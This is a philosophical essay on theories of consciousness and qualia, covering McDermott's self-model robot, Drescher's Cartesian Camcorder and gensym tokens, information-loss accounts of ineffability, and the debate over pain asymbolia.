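McDermott acknowledges that his argument for the identity claim depends on a science that doesn't yet exist. He assumes that researchers will find self-models of the right kind in human brains and will explain everything neurons do as computation. They could then explain every report of a sensation without mentioning anything beyond virtual consciousness. Anyone who still believed in a separate, real consciousness would have to say that the brain exhibits both, and that the real one isn't needed to explain why people say they have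 it. McDermott thinks this position would be very hard to sustain. Eight years later, in *What Does A Sloman Want?*, McDermott (2009) agreed with the AI researcher Aaron Sloman that there was not yet much productive research to do on constructing conscious machines.

Even if the science succeeds, someone can ask why the "stop" light looks like *this* and the "go" light like *that*, and not the other way round. McDermott answers that his theory doesn't explain this and couldn't. It explains why people have an ineradicable belief in those two qualities, "and therefore why there is nothing else to explain". His argument depends mostly on that inference. An illusionist can accept it, but Chalmers would say that McDermott has explained the belief and not why the lights look as they do. A complete theory of the reports would make McDermott's view more attractive, since a separate quale would have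 no role in producing them, but it wouldn't refute Chalmers.

McDermott also compares qualia both to Godzilla, which doesn't exist, and to wetness, which does. He says the data structures in a robot don't have to be green because they only support a belief in something green, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. A little later he denies that he is abolishing consciousness, since water is really wet even though it consists of atoms that aren't. If qualia are like Godzilla, McDermott is an illusionist. If they are like wetness, he has to say which feature of the robot the greenness *is*, and calling it "a perceptual event as modelled" comes close to treating it as fictional again.

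Readers disagree about which side of this line McDermott falls on. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, groups him with Dennett, who wrote that there are no qualia at all, and grants that the theory has all the characteristics of explaining away. Akman thinks this is unavoidable, because it is hard to see how inputs, outputs and computations could add up to experience. But he regrets that McDermott ignores the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that every mental event is physical but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Davidson's view would be a real difficulty for McDermott, who expects every belief and report to be explained first in computational terms and then in neurological ones.

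Dietrich and Hardcastle (2002), in *A Connecticut Yalie in King Descartes' Court*, complain that theories like McDermott's introduce representations that are "something like" an experience, move closer to the real thing, and then drop the qualifier without saying so. The complaint is partly unfair, because McDermott announces the change and spends a section defending it. But that section relies on evidence he doesn't have, and the rest of the chapter doesn't supply it, so the colour robot shows at most that a system could say what people say about colour.

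Dietrich and Hardcastle also argue that no theory could do better. Most people feel that their experiences could be the same whatever the physical world were like, which the reviewers call the Cartesian intuition. They suppose that consciousness itself produces this intuition. If so, every conscious reader will find any physical explanation of consciousness unconvincing, even a correct one. McDermott had already warned that the right materialist theory would sound like explaining consciousness away. Dietrich and Hardcastle accuse him of treating implausibility as a virtue, and it's true that his warning doesn't support his theory, since a false theory would sound wrong too. But if every theory is bound to sound wrong, the implausibility of his isn't evidence against it.

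They suggest that if such a theory made good predictions, scientists might accept it without believing it, as they do with quantum mechanics. They add that McDermott's theory doesn't yet make good predictions. It does imply that people will report no sensation when a perceptual event doesn't reach the self-model. Researchers could test this if they knew where in the brain to find the self-model, but McDermott suspects that it isn't in any one place.

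In a University of Alberta master's thesis on McDermott's book, Stenberg raises a problem about reference. McDermott is a functionalist, meaning he thinks a state's job in a system makes it the mental state it is. But a self-model has to be a model *of* the system that contains it, and Stenberg argues that two systems could be functionally equivalent although only one of them had a self-model. The office inventory can illustrate this with two identical computers that run the same program, each with an entry for "the computer on the third desk". If one stands on that desk and the other is in a different building, they carry out the same steps, but only the first is modelling itself.

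If consciousness required a self-model in this sense, two machines could give identical reports for identical internal reasons while only one was conscious. McDermott wanted to close this kind of gap between function and consciousness, and he could reply using his own account. He compares the robot's symbol for itself to a computer's record of a file, which helps to hold the file together as well as describing it. The robot's symbol "I" refers to the robot partly because it controls what the robot does. An exact duplicate's symbol would control the duplicate, and so would refer to the duplicate. This reply works for robots that act on their self-models, but not for the computer with the inventory. We can explain the reports without settling what the symbols refer to, since the same inner workings will produce the same words either way.

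Stenberg keeps most of the theory but tries to make its qualia more real. He borrows an account of virtual reality from the physicist David Deutsch and proposes that the brain simulates the world, including a self-model that depicts the system running the simulation. The objects in the simulation are real computational objects, so he concludes that an illusion of this kind can also be real. This establishes that something in the brain corresponds to the greenness of a tree. McDermott's critics already accepted that the brain contains representations, but doubted that a representation of greenness was enough to make anything look green.

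### A deaf man with captions

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, a 2025 conference paper from the University of Rochester, Lenhart Schubert takes a different approach to the colour robot's situation. The pretty hard problem is to find general criteria for predicting which beings have subjective experiences. Schubert defends symbolic representations in both brains and machines, but he thinks symbols alone can't produce qualia.

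Schubert imagines Bob, who lost his hearing as an adult but can still speak normally. Bob wears sunglasses that display captions for every sound around him, including speech, birdsong and approaching cars. He tells people they needn't raise their voices, and he remarks on a noisy motorbike. The glasses give him much the same facts as working ears would, and he acts on them, but he has no auditory sensations. Schubert adds that putting the sound processors inside Bob's skull wouldn't give him those sensations if the captions still reached him through his eyes. He describes similar cases for Alice, who is blind and listens to spoken descriptions of what is in front of her, and Charlene, who can't feel pain and wears a suit that warns her of injuries.

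According to Schubert, Bob lacks a close connection between its symbols and the sensory signals they came from. In ordinary vision, a person has a detailed and constantly updated model of the surfaces around her, with a colour and brightness at every point. Labels such as "leaf" or "mug" belong to particular regions of this model, and she can always return to a region and find more detail. Schubert represents each colour as a position in a cylinder. Hue runs around it, purity increases outwards from the centre, and dilution increases downwards, so similar colours are close together. He says that this geometry constrains what colours are like without explaining why they are like anything. He doesn't think anyone could confidently predict that a robot with the whole arrangement would have experiences.

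By this standard, a robot whose reporter received only sentences such as "that house is similar to leaves" would be in Bob's position. McDermott's robot is somewhat better off, because it attaches its similarity judgements to shapes in its visual field. It would still need to be able to explore those shapes for finer detail, as people do when studying the markings on an unfamiliar remote control.

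Bob's case doesn't refute McDermott, however. If someone who knows about his hearing loss asks whether he really perceives sounds, Bob will probably admit that he doesn't. His self-model represents him as reading captions, so on McDermott's theory too he has visual sensations and no auditory ones. A harder case would be a man whose self-model represented the captions as sounds. He would sincerely insist that he heard the motorbike and that he couldn't describe what the noise was like. McDermott would have to say that this man heard it, whereas Schubert's criterion would still rule out auditory sensations, because the man's captions would be no more closely connected to the sound signals than Bob's are.

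A self-model can also describe a machine accurately without attributing qualia to it. In July 2025 Schubert asked Google's language model Gemini what sort of being it was and whether it could see or hear. Its answers described it as a large language model with no cameras, microphones or personal experiences. Schubert calls this objective self-awareness, because other people can check the description, and he attributes it to deliberate engineering and training. Because training shaped the answers, they are poor evidence about whether Gemini experiences anything. But they show that a machine can describe itself in some detail without claiming indescribable sensations, so a designer who wanted McDermott's robot to claim them would have to build a particular kind of self-model.

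## Drescher's gensyms and the Cartesian Camcorder

Gary Drescher's theory of sensation gives memory a much larger role than McDermott's does. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher proposed that a person becomes conscious of a sensation when the brain replays a recording of it, and that the recording represents the sensation by something like a gensym. In 2016 he discussed both ideas with Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser was investigating which beings deserve moral concern, which he thought might depend on whether they are conscious. Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation describe Drescher's intuitions about the algorithms behind experience as "pre-theoretical", so his proposal is best read as a sketch of a mechanism.

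### Recording and replay

Drescher calls the recording system the Cartesian Camcorder. The name plays on "Cartesian theatre", Dennett's mocking term for an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. In Drescher's model, sensations, thoughts and other mental events are unconscious when they happen. The Camcorder records some of them, and other parts of the mind can replay a recording immediately or later. Being conscious of an event consists in replaying its recording.

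Suppose a man is reading when a clock in the next room strikes four. He notices only the last stroke, but can count back through the other three. It is hard to say whether he was conscious of the first stroke when it sounded. On Drescher's model, his brain registered and recorded the stroke at the time, but he became conscious of it only when he replayed the recording.

The Camcorder makes what Drescher calls "smart" recordings, rather than storing raw images and sound as a video camera does. Each recording describes an event in concepts the person already has, and includes how the event relates to him and to other things. The man's recording might amount to "the hall clock struck while I was reading". Replaying it is another mental event, so the Camcorder can record the replay too, and the man can later remember counting the strokes.

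This doesn't start an endless regress, because he can be conscious of the stroke without being conscious of replaying it. But it does mean that a conscious sensation is supposed to consist of one unconscious process working on the record of another. A sceptic could point to a security system that films a corridor and later scans the footage for intruders. Drescher can answer that the footage contains no concepts and doesn't relate the events to the system itself. He also thinks that consciousness requires a certain ability to model the world, one that a system could use to predict the effects of its actions. He doubts that a thermostat, which has only a fixed response to each situation, is conscious of anything. Replay alone doesn't meet these extra requirements, though.

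Muehlhauser suggested that adding algorithms to a system of fixed responses could in principle make it conscious of those responses. Drescher agreed, noting that sneezing is a reflex but people still have an impression of what it is like to sneeze. The Camcorder could explain this if the reflex runs by itself and the Camcorder records it.

The model also explains why sensations seem inherently conscious. Suppose a man wonders whether he is conscious of the chair pressing against his back. To check, he has to examine the sensation, which in this model means replaying a recording of it. Replaying it makes him conscious of it, so the answer is always yes. Similarly, a child who opens the fridge to check whether the light is on will always find it on, and may conclude that it never goes off.

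The man's test is therefore worthless, but that doesn't settle whether his sensations were conscious before he ran it. He would also have got the answer yes every time if they had been conscious from the moment they occurred. Dennett could raise the same doubt about the clock that he raised about the disc and the ring. The man would give the same report whether he heard the first stroke unconsciously and replayed it later, or heard it consciously but paid it no attention until the fourth.

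### From the eye to the report

A recording could contain a full description of a sensation, so the Camcorder doesn't by itself make sensations ineffable. Drescher also hypothesizes that the Camcorder receives information that two sensations, such as light and no light, are different, but no information about how they differ or how the brain processed them.

Suppose a woman sees a red post box. The light from the paint is a mixture of many wavelengths. Her eyes have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, and each kind varies only in how strongly it responds, so her eyes discard most of the detail of the mixture. This is why two paints that reflect different mixtures can look identical. Her visual system compares the three responses, allows for the lighting and produces a pattern of nerve activity. The separate responses may be lost here, but the pattern is still complicated, and a neuroscientist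 could in principle describe it at length.

For Drescher, the important loss comes when the Camcorder makes its recording, because it stores a token, say G1, in place of the pattern. The recording might amount to "I passed the post box on the corner, and it was G1". When the woman replays it, she can tell that G1 also occurs in her recording of a fire engine but not in her recording of a lawn. She has learned to say "red" for things recorded with G1, so she tells a friend that the post box was red. The friend hears the word but doesn't receive her token. If he asks what red looks like, she can mention the fire engine, but she has no description to give him.

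Red is ineffable to her because her recording includes no details of the pattern of nerve activity that makes the post box look red. She also can't list the wavelengths that came from the post box, because her eyes lose that information. But this loss doesn't make red ineffable, since she doesn't feel that the wavelengths are part of how the post box looked.

The comparison with Lisp needs an adjustment, because `gensym` never returns the same symbol twice. If the Camcorder called `gensym` whenever the woman saw something, the post box and the fire engine would get different tokens, and she could never recognise a colour. Her brain would have to create one token for each kind of pattern and keep a table matching tokens to patterns. The reporter can't have access to this table, or the woman could look up G1 and describe the pattern. The table also has to determine how much two patterns can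 differ and still get the same token.

As with the divided wine-tasting machine, a missing description doesn't explain why the woman would claim that no description is possible. Drescher's smart recordings may help explain this. When she replays her walk, she can break down the idea of a post box into a slot, a door and an iron body, but she gets nothing when she tries to break down G1, and the contrast could make the colour seem special. She would still need a way to represent her failure as a fact about the colour. Muehlhauser found it somewhat plausible that gensyms and the Camcorder could produce something like human consciousness if combined with other processes, including a minimal self-model. Drescher agreed that the approach might be productive, but worried that neuroscience and AI weren't advanced enough to produce a compelling model.

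### What an outsider could read

According to Drescher, the woman can't tell her friend how red looks because she herself lacks access to how her brain computes the sensation. An outside observer could in principle find out, for example by identifying the pattern of neural activity behind G1. By contrast, philosophers have often connected the ineffability of sensations with privileged access, the first-person access that people seem to have to their own mental states. On that view, she can't tell him because she is acquainted with something that he can't reach.

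A hotel guest is in a similar position with her key card. By trying doors, she can find out that the card opens room 12 and not room 14, but she can't read the code on it. The clerk at the front desk has a machine that reads the code, so he can learn more about it than she can, even though she carries the card all day.

The woman still has one advantage over the neuroscientist, because she can tell without instruments that the post box matches the fire engine. Drescher's reversal therefore applies only to what the sensation consists of, which she cannot access even though she can easily tell which token she has.

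One might object that the neuroscientist could show her the results, and that after reading a complete description of the pattern behind G1, she would probably still say she couldn't describe how red looks. Drescher can reply that reading gives her a recording of a printout, and nothing in her mind connects the printout to G1 as the hidden table does. She lacks a particular route to the information, which is why Drescher speaks of *first-person* access. A believer in intrinsic qualia will say that the printout leaves out the look of red itself. Drescher's account explains why she would find this claim convincing whether or not it is true.

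### Adding distances

Tokens that can only be the same or different don't capture degrees of similarity, so Drescher and Muehlhauser discussed a more general version of the proposal. In this version, the brain might also pass on comparisons of brightness and hue, or the distance between two colours in RGB space. RGB describes a colour on a screen by its amounts of red, green and blue light, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is (255, 0, 0), a typical orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The distance from red to orange is 165, from red to blue about 361, and from orange to blue about 397.

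If the recording included these distances, the woman could judge that orange is closer to red than to blue, even without access to the three numbers behind each colour. RGB distances only roughly match the similarities people see, so the brain would presumably use another scale. Drescher and Muehlhauser described her sensations as partially ineffable, since she could now say something about how they differ. They thought a similar model might cover sounds, tastes and more complex sensations such as pain.

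It is debatable whether this is still a gensym account. Suppose her tokens for red, orange and blue are G1, G2 and G3. Without the distances, swapping G1 and G3 throughout her mind would change nothing she did, as with gensyms compared by `eq`. But if she has the distances, and an engineer makes the same swap while leaving each distance attached to its original pair of tokens, she will say that orange is closer to blue than to red. The three distances are all different, so any rearrangement of the tokens would change some of her judgements. One can even pick out red by description, as the colour that is 165 from one of the others and 361 from the third. A gensym is supposed to have no properties that a program could use in such a description.

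The tokens are still opaque, though. A Lisp programmer could build the same thing by keeping the gensyms and adding a separate function that returns the distance between any two of them. But the distances then explain some of what she says about colour, which leaves less for the gensyms to explain. The proposal also becomes very similar to McDermott's comparator, with the Camcorder as the main difference.

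*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) explains why people can put relations into words even if their internal signals differ, using the example that a rectangle has four right angles. Two machines may represent rectangles and right angles with different signals, but each has learned to attach the shared words to its own signals, so they agree about the relation. Similarly, the woman and her friend can agree that orange is closer to red than to blue, whatever tokens they use.

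Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, makes a similar comparison with numbers. Peano's axioms define the natural numbers by their arrangement, in which each number has a successor, and various sets can play the role of the number 3. Rapaport suggests that a physical implementation of a colour likewise plays the role of red in an agent's mind. On the version with distances, the woman can describe the role of red but not what plays it. Arithmetic also describes only the role of 3, yet people don't usually complain that 3 is ineffable. Supporters of that version therefore have to explain why a description of red's role seems to leave something out when a description of 3's role doesn't.

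### Shades that people can't recognise again

The gensym account also has a problem with memory, because people can tell apart many more sensations than they can recognise later. According to a book passage that Bownds (2009) quotes, people can distinguish more than 150 wavelengths of light between 430 and 650 nanometres, but can accurately re-identify fewer than 15. They can distinguish about 1,400 steps of pitch but recognise only about 80.

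Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, describes an argument that the philosopher Diana Raffman based on this limit in 1995. People can tell some pairs of shades apart side by side, but not when they see one after the other. Over such short delays, people can normally remember anything they have a concept for, so Raffman concluded that their experience of colour is more finely detailed than their concepts.

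Suppose the woman compares two light blue paint chips and can see that they differ. If she sees the difference because the chips produce different tokens, her recording will contain, say, G7 for the left chip and G8 for the right. She puts them down, and a few seconds later an assistant hands her one and asks if it was on the left. If the chip produces G8, she should know at once that it wasn't, because a stored gensym doesn't fade or drift, and comparing it with another gives a definite answer after any delay. But people in this position can't tell which chip they've been handed.

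Drescher could suppose that people have two tokens for each chip's colour, one for blue and one for the exact shade, and that they quickly lose the second. If they had only one token per chip, losing the one for the left chip would leave them unable to say even that it was blue. The two-token account fits Mandik's claim that people in such experiments are unsure whether the colours match, rather than confident that they do. But it needs an extra assumption about which tokens last, and the comparison with gensyms doesn't explain why the tokens for exact shades should disappear first.

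Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, offers another solution. People can distinguish well over a million colours when surfaces appear side by side, but most observers can reliably match only a few dozen when the surfaces appear one at a time. Philosophers usually attribute the difference to memory. Papineau suggests that people may never have had a separate experience for each of the million shades. On his view, the visual system puts each surface into one of a limited number of categories, and a separate signal indicates that two neighbouring surfaces differ, and perhaps which is redder or brighter. He uses a hundred categories as an illustration and expects painters to have more than other people.

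This fits Drescher's proposal well. The woman's two chips would have the same token, along with a signal that the left one is slightly darker. After she puts them down, she retains the exact token, as the gensym account predicts, but she can't use the signal to identify which chip she is holding later. Papineau also points out that visual processes pass on a conclusion, such as the shape of a surface, without the evidence for it, which is similar to Drescher's barrier.

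On Papineau's view, if someone numbers a series of shades of orange, each just noticeably different from the next, then looking at numbers 23 and 24 together can be exactly like looking at 27 and 28 together. His view also requires the visual system to detect a difference between two colours without first registering each of them precisely. *Fine-Grained Colour Discrimination without Fine-Grained Colour* (2015) argues that vision can do this, and cites the Cornsweet illusion, in which two equally bright areas look different because of a gradual change in brightness at the border between them. The illusion supports the possibility of a separate signal for differences, but it doesn't show how many colour categories people have. Papineau calls his account a speculative simplification.

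Mandik describes an experiment that would make the comparison fairer. Participants would see two similar blues side by side, then the same two swapped, and would say whether the chip on the right was the same as before. Both shades would always appear together, so a change of surroundings couldn't explain a wrong answer. Mandik would explain it by saying that participants see one light blue as darker than another, but their experience doesn't specify the exact shades.

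Raffman objected to explanations of this kind on the grounds that people have a precise concept of pure red and only a rough one of dark reddish orange, yet the two colours look equally specific. Mandik answers that people may not apply any concept of specificity to their experience. The gensym account allows a more direct answer. If the table that assigns tokens is hidden, the reporter can't detect whether a token covers a wide or narrow range of shades, so the two colours would seem equally specific.

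Some evidence suggests that people don't store exact tokens for particular shades. According to Neuroscience News' *Why It's Hard To Remember Colors*, a team led by the Johns Hopkins psychologist Jonathan Flombaum found that people's memories of colours are biased towards the "best" examples of basic colours. Someone who sees an unusual blue will tend to remember a more typical one. If her memory had kept only a token for blue, she would remember every blue in the same way. The bias suggests that some information about the original shade survives and that memory shifts it, which doesn't happen to a gensym.

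### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, have a theory that predicts this kind of shift. They identify the richness of an experience with the amount of information it contains, and its ineffability with the amount of information that is lost on the way to memory or words. Let *S* be the experience and *M* the message someone uses to describe it. The loss is then

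*H*(*S* | *M*) = *H*(*S*) − *I*(*S*; *M*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to specify the experience, and *I*(*S*; *M*) is the number of bits the message supplies. Suppose the woman could be seeing any of eight equally likely shades and has two colour words, each covering four shades. Specifying the shade takes three bits and her word supplies one, so two bits are lost.

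Ji and colleagues trace much of the loss to attractors, which are stable patterns of brain activity that nearby patterns tend to turn into. Similarly, a marble dropped onto a dented tray rolls into one of the dents, and its final position doesn't reveal exactly where it landed. Ji and colleagues suggest that working memory settles in the same way, and that only the stable pattern lasts long enough to influence speech. Many different courses of brain activity end in the same pattern, so the reporter receives less information than the activity contained. Putting that information into words loses more of it. For example, someone who says she "saw a fat cat" has left out its colour, size and pose.

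They cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where each small group of neurons had one to three distinct kinds of response, with abrupt switches between them. A simple classifier identified the sounds with 86.2% accuracy using only the kind of response each group gave, compared with 87.3% using the full activity. These results support the idea that brains sort sounds into discrete states, but the sorting lost little of the information needed to tell these sounds apart. So the existence of attractors doesn't show that much information is lost.

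A gensym needn't lose any information in this sense. If each of the eight shades has its own token, the token determines which shade it is, and the loss is zero bits. But the woman still can't say anything about what the shade is like. Ji and colleagues also use a second measure, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. In their example, Bob happens to think about Beethoven almost every time Alice thinks about tennis. Anyone who knew this could infer Alice's thoughts from Bob's, so little information is lost on the first measure. But Bob's thought of Beethoven would help very little in constructing a thought about tennis, so the loss is high on the second. A gensym is related to the pattern behind it in the same arbitrary way, so on the second measure a gensym account can also be an account of lost information, provided that the reporter doesn't have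 the table.

The theories make different predictions about very simple sensations. If a creature can sense only light or no light, its experience of light contains at most one bit. The word "light" conveys that bit completely, so on the first measure nothing about the experience is ineffable. On Drescher's account, the creature could say which of the two it was sensing but could not describe either.

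People's reports about simple and complicated experiences seem to favour Drescher here. A busy street contains far more information than a plain red wall, and any description of the street leaves most of it out. But people usually feel that they could keep describing the street for as long as someone would listen, while they soon run out of things to say about the wall. Philosophers who discuss ineffability tend to choose examples like the wall. Ji and colleagues could reply that experiencing red isn't simple. They point out that most people would call red warm and aggressive, and that such associations make colour far richer than a three-dimensional space of similarities. But people can put these associations into words, so the associations don't explain why red feels beyond words.

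The information-loss account explains memory better, because it predicts that recollections will be poorer than the experiences themselves and will shift towards stable patterns, as Flombaum's team found with colours. The two theories could also describe different stages of one process. Ji and colleagues note that a symbol can label an attractor without describing where it lies among the possible states of the brain. If the reporter received only that label, it would have something much like one of Drescher's gensyms. Attractors would explain why people can't recognise exact shades, and the label would explain why they can't describe even the shades they do recognise.

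Ji and colleagues also suggest why people report that something is missing. A reporter that only receives a gensym has no sign that the brain has withheld anything. But the amount of information lost depends on the state of the brain, so the brain could estimate it, and someone could then say that her experience contained more than she could express. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) relatedly proposes that consciousness puzzles people because they feel social discomfort at losing so much whenever they put their experience into words. Both proposals would explain a feeling that there is more to say. But the woman with the post box complains that she doesn't know how to begin describing red, and an estimate of how much she had left out wouldn't by itself produce that complaint.

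## Pain as a label that cannot be questioned

No gensym is better or worse than any other, but a burn hurts, and the person who has it wants it to stop. Suppose a woman's brain records burns with the token G4 and warm baths with G5. Exchanging the two tokens everywhere in her brain would not change her behavior. But if an engineer exchanged them in the records and not in the mechanisms that make her pull away from burns and linger in baths, she would jump out of the bath and rest her hand on the stove. On a token account, then, the badness of a burn has to come from how the rest of her mind treats the token.

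### The robot in the burning building

A reflex can make a robot jerk back from a hot surface, but getting out of a burning building takes a long series of planned actions. McDermott argues that the robot needs a goal for this, which in AI is a structure describing a situation the system tries to bring about. He gives his robot two goals, to be out of the building and to know whether anyone is still inside. If there is no reason to think anyone is inside, the robot's owners may prefer that it save itself, but the search takes priority if fewer people have come out than went in.

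Suppose the robot weighs the two goals by scoring finding someone at 1,000 and its own destruction at −200 (the numbers are invented). At first it estimates that staying gives it a 10% chance of finding someone and a 20% chance of destruction. Staying is worth 100 − 40 = 60, so it keeps searching. As the heat rises and it finds more empty rooms, the chances become 5% and 60%. Staying is now worth 50 − 120 = −70, so the robot runs. It can justify this decision by citing the scores, which it has no justification for.

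In McDermott's story, the robot meets another robot, the controller of the house, which has orders to burn itself up. The controller asks why the robot is taking corridor A and not corridor B, and the robot answers that corridor A has less fire. Then the controller asks why the robot doesn't want to be destroyed, and the robot has no answer. It might say that its designers made it that way, but that would give the cause of its goal, and the controller asked for a reason.

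McDermott thinks every planner must have some evaluations it cannot question. To question a value, a system has to weigh considerations for and against it, and something has to settle how much those considerations count. He concludes that a creature that could question the value of everything would never act. A designer could change which value is beyond question, for instance by making the owners' happiness the robot's only ultimate value. But the robot could rarely judge everything that affected their happiness, so McDermott expects a direct desire to survive would work better.

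This argument shows that a planner has to take some value for granted each time it makes a decision, but not that any particular value is always beyond question. A person can ask one day whether her career is worth the damage to her health, and another day whether her health is worth so much effort. McDermott's robot can't question the value of its survival in this way, but only because it was designed that way.

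The robot also evaluates its sensor readings. In the burning room, its temperature sensors go out of range. While it stays, it has to keep spending computing time on checking whether to act on the readings. McDermott describes their label as "unpleasant but bearable". The robot classifies the heat as something to avoid or flee from, with no further reason. McDermott thinks the reasons may as well stop at heat, because heat is easier to detect than damage and usually accompanies it, though a designer could have made the robot dislike heat only as a sign of coming damage.

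He claims only that the robot has "something like a quale of unpleasantness". Wine and cheese can be equally pleasant and still taste different, so pleasantness is at most one dimension of an experience, and he doubts that a sensation could be pure pain with no other characteristics. He does think pleasantness is part of the quale, because turkey tastes different before and after Thanksgiving dinner. But the turkey may taste the same, and the diner may no longer want it. Dennett's coffee tasters couldn't tell whether the taste or their liking for it had changed.

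### A value and a quality

If the robot scores every input from −10 to 10, a fire and a dose of radiation might both get −9, so it needs something besides the score to tell them apart. McDermott combines the scores with the sensory qualities he has already given the robot, which it can distinguish but not analyse, as with the colours it compares. Unpleasantness plus one quality is a "fearlike" state, and unpleasantness plus another is a "painlike" one.

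McDermott builds emotions in the same way. Fear combines a belief that something is likely to happen, a preference that it not happen, and sensations peculiar to fear. Regret combines a belief that something has already happened, a preference that it hadn't, and different sensations. An android with no preferences couldn't answer "Should we go left or right?" unless someone told it which criteria to use. McDermott argues that once it adopts those criteria without question, it has preferences like anyone else's.

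We can write the robot's painlike state as the pair (−9, *q*), where *q* is the quality. This format also allows the pair (0, *q*), the quality of pain without its badness. This seems odd because people don't usually experience a burn as a neutral sensation with a bad mark attached, but McDermott could reply that the reporter normally receives the quality and the badness together and has no occasion to separate them.

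### Does the penalty hurt?

A driver can set a navigation program to avoid toll roads. The program then adds a large penalty to every route with a toll and cannot question it, but nobody thinks that toll roads hurt the program. Similarly, McDermott's robot can no more question its desire to survive than its dislike of heat, and a desire to survive isn't a pain. So the lack of a further reason can't be what makes the heat label resemble pain.

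McDermott can answer that the heat label applies to a state the robot is in now, and that this state keeps drawing the robot's attention. A laptop meets both conditions when its processor overheats, since the temperature reading interrupts other work, speeds up the fan and slows the machine down. Few people would say the laptop is in pain, but it lacks a self-model that represents it as repelled by the heat. McDermott's best reply is therefore to combine all the parts and ask what is missing. The robot has a quality it can recognise but not describe, an aversion it can't reason away, a constant demand on its attention, and a self-model that attributes all of this to "I". A sceptic will say that the robot still isn't in pain, but McDermott can explain why the robot would insist that it is.

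As with colours, the label explains the report, but a sceptic can still deny the sensation. It explains why people report that pain is bad better than opacity explains why they report that sensations are ineffable, because a label meaning "to be avoided" already contains most of what someone means by calling a pain bad.

### Drescher's reversal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple picture in which pleasure is a single feature that makes experiences good and attractive, and pain is its opposite. In this picture, people avoid pain because they recognise that it is bad. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Drescher reverses the explanation. He holds that people have a built-in tendency to avoid certain sensations. They observe this tendency in their own thoughts and emotions, then treat it as a property of the sensation, its "intrinsic undesirability".

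Many built-in tendencies don't seem to produce such a belief. People blink at a puff of air, for example, without thinking that the puff is bad in itself. Drescher can reply that blinking needs only a fixed response, like a thermostat's, whereas a person deciding whether to pick up a hot pan has to predict the burn and give it a low value. She could then mistake that low value for a property of the pain.

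Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, defends the opposite view, that unpleasant experiences are intrinsically unpleasant and their badness doesn't come from any motivation outside them. Katz (2008) raises a related difficulty for the claim that people project badness onto things. Someone who hates oysters may think that disgustingness is a property of oysters, but a friend who enjoys them can show her that it depends on her reaction. Katz asks where there is room for this kind of error when she judges that her own suffering is bad. Drescher needs a gap between the sensation and the reaction to it, and he suggests that a rare neurological condition may be evidence of one.

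### Patients whose pain doesn't bother them

Nineteenth-century neurologists used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect signs with their meanings (Klein and Duval, 2023, *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*). In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel applied the word to a patient who seemed to feel pain but was indifferent to it. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of pain asymbolia since then.

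The main clinical study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), examined six patients with damage to one side of the brain. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes the tests, which included pinpricks, pinching, painful heat and heavy pressure. The patients flinched little or not at all, none became angry, and some laughed. Their heart rates and sweating still responded normally, according to *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014).

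The researchers also gave three of the patients a gradually increasing stimulus and asked when it became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, the patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, and five healthy people did so at 3.9. The gap between painful and intolerable was over 600% greater for the patients. An earlier patient, whom Stengel studied with another colleague in 1937, said that a stimulus hurt a bit but "doesn't bother me".

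Drescher thinks the usual link between pain sensations and avoidance is broken in such cases. In McDermott's terms, the patients would have the pair (0, *q*). But Drescher's opponents can explain them too. If people avoid pain because it feels bad, brain damage that removed the bad feeling would also remove the avoidance. The patients seem to have lost both, so we can't tell from their condition which depended on the other.

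Philosophers also dispute whether patients with asymbolia have lost the badness of pain at all. Bain compares the two possibilities to a security system that detects an intruder but fails to sound the alarm, and one whose alarm sounds but nobody responds. Nikola Grahek, who brought asymbolia to other philosophers' attention, thought that the patients' pain lacked the component that makes pain unpleasant. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, so the condition shows nothing about the intrinsic nature of pain. Griffith and Kind report that he compares them to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise that the order is for him.

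Klein's account fits some behaviour that a missing component in the patients' pain wouldn't explain, because the behaviour has nothing to do with feeling pain. Patients didn't react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives. One recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did nothing and was almost run over.

Bain accepts that the patients don't care about their bodies, but asks why, if their pain is still unpleasant, they say it isn't and don't even grimace. He proposes that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as something to be avoided, and that it can do this only for someone who cares about her body. On this view, the patients don't grimace because their pain isn't unpleasant, and their lack of care for their bodies also explains why they are indifferent to hammers.

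Bain's "to be avoided" is very close to McDermott's label, but the two work differently. McDermott's robot dislikes heat for its own sake. If an engineer erased the label on its heat readings, it would sit in the fire but still dodge a hammer. To make it behave like the patients, the engineer would have to calculate the labels on heat, hammers and warnings from a single stored value for keeping its body intact, and then set that value to zero. So if Bain is right, the badness of human pain depends on caring about keeping one's body intact, even though a person in pain can't cite that care as her reason. The stored value couldn't cover everything about the body, because Schilder and Stengel's patient still drank when she was thirsty. Bain suggests that people may care separately about avoiding damage and about meeting the body's needs.

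All of this assumes the patients feel pain, which Griffith and Kind doubt. When Schilder and Stengel's patient was pricked on the hand, she said it hurt but wondered whether the pain was in her heart. Two patients in another study repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many patients also had trouble understanding or producing language, so their answers are hard to interpret. On this view, the patients can recognise a harmful stimulus, as the threshold test showed, without feeling a pain that has lost its badness.

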